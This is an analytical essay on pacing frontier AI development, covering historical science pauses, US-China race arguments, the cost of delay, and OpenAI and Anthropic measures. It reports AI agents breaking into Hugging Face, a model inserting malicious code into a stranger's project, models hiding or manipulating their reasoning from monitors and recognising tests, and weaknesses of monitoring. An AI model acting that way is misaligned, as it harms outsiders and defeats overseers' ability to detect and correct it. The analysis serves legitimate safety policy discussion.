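In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will study these bottlenecks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they treat alignment as only one of many defences. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected. They object that some of the industry's strongest critics concentrate on slowing capabilities because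 these critics, like the industry's chief executives, believe superintelligence would overcome every bottleneck. But they grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", and they plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended research, as an early warning.

*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the only disagreement left is whether AI will eventually do everything a person can. It argues that AI probably will, since developers can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train on the recordings. That argument is mostly about jobs, and even there it goes too far, because a system with every human ability would still have to wait for a clinical trial to finish.

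For catastrophic risk, the more important weakness is that some harms don't require adoption. Adoption is slow when hospitals, banks and regulators have to agree to it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having to adopt them, and a criminal can use downloaded weights without an institution's approval. AI companies also adopt new models faster than anyone, often before release. Slow adoption therefore protects well against harm from ordinary commercial use but provides almost no protection against harm from experiments.

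Resilience does help in both cases. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and a careful maintainer rejected the suspicious code in the British test. But people need time to build defences, so how fast new abilities arrive still matters somewhat under a policy of resilience.

### How biologists and physicists handled dangerous experiments

Scientists in other fields have had reason to control experiments, not just products and their uses. Biologists have repeatedly restricted experiments, and physicists have at least checked whether theirs were safe before going ahead.

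In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to let most experiments resume under containment that matched the risk, and to put off a few that seemed too dangerous. Some of the containment relied on strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines for the research it funded.

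Scientists seem to have kept to the voluntary pause, and no known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, but this can't show that the rules prevented one. Later experiments suggested that the original fears had been exaggerated, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years. Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 a San Francisco group racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified.

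The pause in recombinant DNA research that ended at Asilomar in 1975 shows that researchers can stop before anyone gets hurt and resume once they know more. AI developers would find this harder to do. Most of the scientists at Asilomar worked at universities and depended on public funders, who could enforce the rules by withholding grants, whereas frontier developers depend on investors and customers. AI developers also have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria used to make DNA experiments safer, because testing a model that can't hack doesn't show how well the original can.

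The second biological case began in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In 2014, US government laboratories had several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals.

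The pause stopped about twenty projects, and the NIH soon let roughly half of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of proposed work on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Only a handful of projects went through that review in the following years. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered a new pause on dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the policy.

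This record is poor compared with Asilomar's. The controls applied to federally funded work, so they didn't reach private or foreign laboratories, and scientists never agreed on which experiments they covered. In 2016, for example, the NIH decided that US-funded work on bat coronaviruses involving a laboratory in Wuhan fell outside the pause, and critics still dispute that decision. Scientists also disagreed about the size of the danger. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the expected deaths from one year of work at one laboratory at between 2,000 and 1.4 million. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, thought the risk was lower by many orders of magnitude.

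Both problems are worse in AI. A funding pause would have little effect on companies that pay for their own research. A virologist who makes a virus more transmissible usually intends to, but an AI developer can accidentally make a model better at hacking while trying to make it better at programming, so it would be hard to write a list of forbidden experiments.

In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start a new particle collider in New York, newspapers reported that its collisions might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, commissioned similar reviews before it started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. The reviewers found no danger, and neither laboratory restricted its experiments.

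Physicists' main argument for the safety of colliders was that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. This argument was incomplete, because anything dangerous that a cosmic ray made would probably fly off into space, while a collider might leave it moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. Physicists responded by pointing to dense stars that would have trapped such objects and still exist.

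The reviews still drew two criticisms that matter for AI. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, noted that one of the reassuring bounds, a 1 in 50 million chance, amounts to 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg added that a calculated risk may be smaller than the chance of a mistake in the calculation. Suppose reviewers calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, but their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the true risk if it is wrong is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

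AI developers couldn't write a safety review like CERN's, because they can't calculate the danger from well-tested laws and large language models have no precedent in nature. They could still copy the order of events at CERN, where people outside the project checked a specific argument for safety before anyone switched the machine on.

Scientists have treated experiments as hazards in their own right, and this was widely accepted. Controls on those experiments worked best when researchers agreed on what was dangerous and a funder could enforce that agreement.

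### Learning from the most capable models

Supporters of the ferret experiments said the work would reveal which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Many AI researchers similarly argue that people learn to make powerful models safe by building them. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this argument well in *Against racing to AGI*, though they oppose racing. Findings about a weak model may not hold for a strong one, so researchers need strong models to study. Strong models might also do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of about human ability and use it to align more powerful systems. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, reportedly without ever giving the team the promised fifth of the company's computing power.

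Recent experience supports the first half of this argument. To study how agents organise an attack through an improvised message board, researchers needed models capable of organising one. Likewise, to study how models recognise when people are testing them, they needed models that could do so.

But these are reasons to study the best existing models, which a laboratory could do for years without training a better one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that when AI develops twice as fast, people have half as long to work with models at each level of ability. For example, 200 safety researchers who get six months at each level put in 100 researcher-years per level. If each level lasts only three months, they put in 50 and would have to become twice as productive to compensate.

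Another reply uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, the most capable AI it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built. It is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Tests and forecasts show the developer where both lie, but that helps only if it can stop before the frontier leaves the range. Much safety research is meant to provide such warnings, including tests for dangerous abilities and audits for hidden goals. Racing makes it harder to stop, so it reduces the value of the research meant to make the race safe.

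Some of the dangers also aren't technical. A perfectly aligned model would still follow the orders of whoever controlled it, and better alignment research wouldn't stop two countries from fighting over who gets AGI first. Laws and treaties address those problems, and faster AI doesn't speed up the work of legislators.

The argument still has some force despite these objections. If each generation of models has dangers that earlier generations showed no sign of, then a long pause would teach people a lot about old models but leave them ignorant of the next one's new dangers. Developers would still face those dangers when the pause ended, though with better tools for noticing trouble.

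### Handing the lead to a rival

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. President Trump rejected the idea within two days, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has argued the point most persistently. In June, he named a Chinese lead as the country's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America's ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September, he was saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). The reasoning is that if AGI gives whoever controls it power over everyone else, a careful country that comes second loses its safety as well as its lead.

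In October, Bessent dismissed warnings that came without solutions, but he also told the heads of AI laboratories to take responsibility for making their work safe (金融界, *美财长贝森特批评Anthropic、OpenAI等风险警告*, 2026). In the same interview he accepted that safe development and closer cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). In November he described a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", in which the two governments would compare how they test models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. Neither side promised to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

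Sacks's position is harder to make consistent. In June he said the American lead over China was six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But if those two companies stopped, China would catch up just as quickly as if a regulator had stopped them.

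#### How much time a lead buys

The length of the lead limits how far one country can slow down alone. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and cuts its speed to a fraction s of its rival's. The gap then shrinks by 1 − s months of progress every month, so the rival draws level after L/(1 − s) months. At full speed, the leader would have covered the same ground in sL/(1 − s) months. The extra time it has gained is

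L/(1 − s) − sL/(1 − s) = L.

By Sacks's figures, the US could spend six to nine extra months on safety before it lost the lead, whether it stopped completely or slowed slightly for years. That is enough time for many thorough assessments, but probably not for solving alignment.

The result assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Bessent cast doubt on that when he told Congress that Chinese firms "distill" closed American models, which means training their own models on those models' answers, according to Revell (2026), in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*. If half of a rival's progress comes from copying the leader, the rival slows down when the leader does, and the extra time doubles to between 12 and 18 months. Bessent's remedy was more American open-source AI, which might win customers from Chinese models but would also give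 Chinese developers more to copy.

#### How the calls sounded in Beijing

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to calls for a slower AI race on 14 September by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The next day, he said that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI getting out of control (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026). He also pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

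Qi (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who saw both the calls to slow down and the refusals as ways of holding China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The article also cites a Stanford finding that the best American models now outperform the best Chinese ones by only 2.7%.

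A state newspaper has its own reasons for saying this, but Ma's suspicion had some basis. Amodei's letter also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China and crack down on distillation. Whatever their merits, a Chinese official would read the letter as proposing that China fall further behind before everyone slows down. That offer is unlikely to persuade a rival to hold back, though we can infer little from this about how China would respond to a more balanced one.

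#### Whether winning is worth it

People who favour racing to AGI expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough for complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept many of the racers' assumptions but doubt that a small lead would provide this advantage. If AI advances through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which factories have to make.

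A big lead would also be hard to keep. AI companies are generally thought to reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can stop the most determined attack by a well-resourced state. A rival could therefore steal the leader's model weights. If theft failed and the leader seemed close to domination, the rival might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, which makes a race between nuclear powers dangerous even for the side that is ahead.

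Recursive self-improvement might quickly give a country a large lead. But developing AI that fast would also make the country more likely to lose control of it, and then no country would have the advantage.

The obvious objection is that a rival may race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain of this, but they argue that such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes a rival more likely to join in. In 2025 they could cite low government investment and freely moving researchers as evidence that no race to AGI was under way. That argument is weaker now. By September 2026 American officials were describing a race and promising to win it, and even the evidence that China wasn't racing dated from before its models nearly caught up with American ones.

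One alternative they consider is deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. They think this might gain time but couldn't last, because better algorithms would eventually let developers work without large, conspicuous data centres. It could also go badly wrong if one side misread the other's intentions, or if cyberattacks stopped working and missiles were the only option left. They prefer international agreements that let each side verify what the other is doing and that punish cheating severely enough to make it unattractive.

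People who want a slowdown disagree about how much of one is necessary. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he therefore wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and wants the US then to push hard for a negotiated agreement. If China raced regardless, he would have research resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

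An agreement to slow AI might have public support. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. But an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Those treaties are still the best evidence that bitter rivals can limit a technology they fear.

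### What delay would cost

About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI could cure common diseases, delaying it out of caution would also lead to deaths. The economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that if AI reduces mortality, even fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much of their income they should spend on making it less dangerous. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person in a year.

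How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. Jones starts with a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. A full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further dollar removes a little less. He gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

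| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future people count for as much as twice the value of those now alive | 29.5 | 0.56% |

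Jones also ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. As a rough test, it is best to spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP removes, the number of years, and the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

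The figures for effectiveness are guesses, and it is hard to imagine safety research absorbing 15.8% of GDP when so few people know how to do it. The more useful result is that even a selfish person who doesn't care about future generations should usually want to spend at least 1% of GDP, or roughly $290 billion a year in the US. This supports doing more safety research, but it doesn't directly support doing less AI research, since Jones takes the development of AI as given.

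A cruder calculation compares delay with risk. Suppose powerful AI would halve the number of deaths in a world of eight billion people. A year's delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, or 0.375% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive now, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. With a total risk of 1%, as in Jones's main case, a delay of more than 2.7 years would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. With a total risk of 10%, the limit is about 27 years. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. People who value lives in the same way may therefore disagree about delay only because they estimate the risk differently.

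This sum overstates the harm of delay because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill the young. A year's delay in research may also delay the benefits by less than a year. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the argument that clinical trials, not drug discovery, hold medicine back. If so, speeding up trials would save more lives than speeding up AI research, and slowing frontier research would lose fewer lives than the sum assumes. But the sum also understates the harm of delay by leaving out everything AI might do besides prevent deaths, including making poor countries richer.

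### What would make the objections right

Regulating only released systems would be enough if developers could reliably contain a model until its release and prevent the theft of its weights. Several years of experiments without an escape would be good evidence that they can, provided outsiders had full access to the records. The argument from slow adoption also requires people to strengthen their defences faster than attackers gain new abilities.

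Safety research can justify a fast-moving frontier only if people cannot learn what they need from existing models and developers are willing to stop when the findings are bad. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack is some evidence of that willingness, although the pause came after the damage.

The rival-country argument holds only if a lead of months would be decisive, the rival would race whatever the US did, and the winner would stay in control of its own AI. It would be much stronger with evidence that China had refused a fair and verifiable offer. The case against delay holds only if the risk is small or extra time wouldn't reduce it, and if the lack of better models is the main thing holding up the benefits.

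Few people could consistently hold all five objections. If institutions absorb AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a rival that develops advanced AI six months earlier is unlikely to dominate the world, and a few months' delay does less harm than the optimists fear. If AI is powerful enough for a short lead to be decisive, there is little reason to expect an accident inside the leading laboratory to stay small.

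## What AI companies have proposed and done

Some leaders of the top AI labs agree with much of the criticism of how their labs work. During 2026 they signed a joint statement, published essays calling for slower progress, and postponed some of their training. The postponements have mostly lasted weeks, although reducing the danger might take an extra year or two, according to the essays.

### The employees' statement

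In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research.

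The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development but didn't ask anyone to use it yet. That made the statement easy to sign, which may explain why some of the signatories are so senior. The first twenty include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Eight of the twenty worked at Anthropic, and none worked at xAI or a Chinese company.

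John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. Such knowledge is valuable if AI development is an assurance game, in which each developer would hold back if the others did. A public list of rivals' chief scientists is decent evidence that the others would like to be able to slow down, though most of the signatories can't commit their employers to anything.

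### The view from OpenAI's research chief

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a fuller argument in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, three days after the company released its Astra model. He starts from the idea that developers grow AI more than they design it. They repeat a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, and a large training run is an experiment whose result sometimes surprises them.

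The hard part of alignment, in his account, is getting a model to keep its values in situations that its training didn't cover. Developers can reward it for following written principles, but this works best in the kinds of situations that training covers. They can also shape its character through the text it learns from, but later training on very hard tasks can teach it to compromise those values to reach a goal. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into computers but still followed a rule against manipulating people.

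OpenAI depends heavily on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning.

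This is the most credible part of the essay, because Pachocki has seen the test results and is admitting that his company's main safety approach is getting weaker. It is also a reason to doubt that monitors that would have caught the Hugging Face attack will catch the next attack.

He thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI, but he doesn't think this excuses recklessness. He wants companies to point their automated research at alignment and to coordinate a slowdown, with safety standards that developers must meet before going further. But as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* points out, he announced no immediate slowdown. His explanation of OpenAI's research matches the race models unusually closely for a statement from inside a company. He wrote that OpenAI directs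 its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, while doubting that the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate.

Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, would prefer the reverse and blames competition for the choice. If OpenAI can choose which abilities to advance, developers could delay the ones that speed up AI research instead of slowing everything down.

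In the Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "Silicon Valley's talk of braking mustn't scare us"), 底线思维 (2026) asks how OpenAI will understand the automated researcher it wants to work on alignment if it can't reliably follow its models' reasoning. People can often check work they couldn't have done themselves, such as a software repair, which partly answers the objection. But alignment work is the hardest to check, so Pachocki needs a better answer than the essay provides.

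### Amodei's plan

Six days later, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for becoming convinced that AI must advance more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess, and it describes an attack far larger than the one on Hugging Face, where the agents reached 41 workers. The plan still makes sense if such an attack is several years further away than Amodei guesses.

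The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says this needs government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
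3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Amodei also explains why he thought a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive people or attack computers to any serious degree, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from studying them. Today's models can, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. He concludes that researchers should take the time to study capable models now that they exist, whereas opponents of a slowdown treat the need for such models as a reason to keep building.

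Other leaders quickly agreed. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. These endorsements committed their companies to little, since Altman said only that OpenAI was considering a slowdown. Musk's company had just received an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

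*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turns the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit, the newest idea, would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters.

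### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI had slowed some of its work before either man published an essay. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then decided, one kind of work at a time, what could safely resume.

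On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, which had no part in the attack, might be capable enough at hacking to count as "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework. It said it was pausing internal work with Astra that fell short of new security controls. The framework required OpenAI to slow development at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. Although many companies had softened their frameworks, in this case a rule written in advance led a developer to pause some work in the middle of a race.

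The new safeguards require substantial computing power. Small detectors check a model's internal activity for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote. The detectors may partly make up for the declining value of written reasoning, since they don't depend on it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. A rival with the same number of chips and no monitoring could therefore run 20% more agents. The race models are based on the assumption that safety and speed compete for resources, and OpenAI has published a figure for one such tradeoff.

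Much of OpenAI's other work continued. The company released Astra 27 days after announcing the slowdown. In mid-August, around the time of the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune's report on the company's research measurements. The pause may have raised the count, because OpenAI did smaller training runs while its largest was on hold.

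Anthropic initially saw no need to follow, saying that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August. Two weeks earlier, though, British testers had described Mythos 5's attempt to slip malicious code into a stranger's project. By late September, Anthropic too had reported slowing its reinforcement learning to improve safety, as Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

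The disagreement in August was partly about what should trigger a slowdown. Under OpenAI's rule for Astra, the company had to act when the model might be able to do serious damage, whether or not it had tried to. Anthropic's answer depended on the model's behaviour and on confidence in its safeguards. Outsiders can check a rule based on ability more easily, but such a rule can hold back a safe model. A rule based on behaviour avoids that problem if the company can tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when tested, which is getting harder with newer models.

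### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's largest delay came in the autumn, when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from its main body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the decision, and Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

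Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes what the company risked, but it would take almost nine such delays to gain the extra year he hoped for in September. The delay may also slow progress by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and then train a better model.

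Anthropic also adopted a short version of its own speed limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. How much this slows research depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which can carry on with the work in the meantime. If the new model makes research g times as fast, a wait of w days sets research back by

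w(1 − 1/g) days,

counted at the new, faster pace.

| Length of wait | Days lost if the new model makes research 20% faster | Days lost if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 2.3 | 7 |
| 60 days (lower figure proposed for the law) | 10 | 30 |
| 90 days (upper figure) | 15 | 45 |

The rule slows research only a little when a model is a small improvement, but much more when it is a big jump, which is when people most need time to examine it. Fourteen days is still very short, given that METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have come out months after the dates they cover. The wait is slightly longer than the ten days of testing that annawang suggested developers complete before using a model internally for anything else. But Anthropic's rule covers only research on capabilities, so staff may use the model for other work from the first day.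 Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and described Amodei's September plan as slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and repeated that the driver has to stop. Even on his assumption that the most dangerous stretch lasts six more generations of Claude, the waits would total only 84 days, and they would set research back by half that if each generation doubled the speed of research. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step. It could be worthwhile if Anthropic publishes what its testers found in those two weeks that they would otherwise have missed.

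### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the results. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

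Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and should own no shares in the company they assess. Anthropic began with METR, is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

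Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. The evidence missing from METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research shows that this power matters. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers at least know where material is missing. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for that study, as Lorica points out.

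METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, and in August METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. It can therefore annoy a developer without endangering its finances, but it still needs developers to give it access so that it can do assessments.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR as an auditor. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

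The point about authority is the hardest to answer. METR has shown some independence, for example by publishing its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. But if its evaluators saw something alarming, they could only report it and hope that Anthropic or the government would act. A law requiring embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, could protect them from dismissal. The law would be much stronger if it also let them, or an official they report to, stop an experiment.

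Cotra, who works at METR, worries instead that AI companies' claims about losing control of a model are mostly too vague for an auditor to prove or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to act more like scientists, gathering new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, and outside researchers could judge whether the evaluators were any good. On this view, redactions do more damage than they seem to, because they often remove the details another company would need to repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

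Embedded evaluators also create a security risk, because an evaluator with access to unreleased models is an attractive target for anyone who wants to steal one. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, they probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Measuring a slowdown

If developers promise to slow down, others need a way to check whether they have. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of their research. OpenAI mainly measures what goes into research, such as the amount of agent work for each day of human work (3.1 days). Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the company thinks publishing such figures should eventually be compulsory. Anthropic tracks how quickly its models' benchmark scores rise and estimates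 how much of the gain comes from AI.

Some of OpenAI's less publicized statistics may be more useful as warning signs. Fortune reports that agents needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took them four to eight hours. Researchers also handed over very little high-level planning to the agents. If agents began to finish most long tasks without help and also plan the research, AI research would be close to running without people, whatever the ratio of agent days to human days.

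Neither company's main measure could verify a slowdown. If OpenAI moved half of its agents from capabilities research to safety research, capabilities research would fall by half, but OpenAI's ratio would stay at 3.1. Anthropic's index changes only when a new model is tested, so a slowdown might not show for months. To verify a slowdown, evaluators would need to know how a company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, which METR never got to establish at Anthropic.

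### What investors will accept

Amodei announced the six-week delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The week before, they had dipped below their $83 offering price. On the morning of the announcement they rose about 8% to $98.85, according to Parekh.

The share price on one morning is weak evidence that shareholders don't punish caution, and investors may have welcomed the news because it was so mild. They had just learned that the head of the company regarded six weeks as a big sacrifice and a full pause as undesirable. Their reaction to a year's delay would be better evidence. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh the public good against profit, but shareholders who dislike the result can still sell. A listed company also pays many of its staff in shares whose price they can check every day, which gives the people who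 would have to slow down a personal reason not to.

### Which dangers the measures address

The measures that companies have taken or requested affect different parts of the problem.

| Measure | Danger it could reduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's isolation and monitoring of experiments | Agents harming outsiders during training or tests | Monitors may miss models that conceal their plans |
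| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Training ahead of the safeguards | Other research continued |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Theft of weights and poor alignment | It covers one model at one company |
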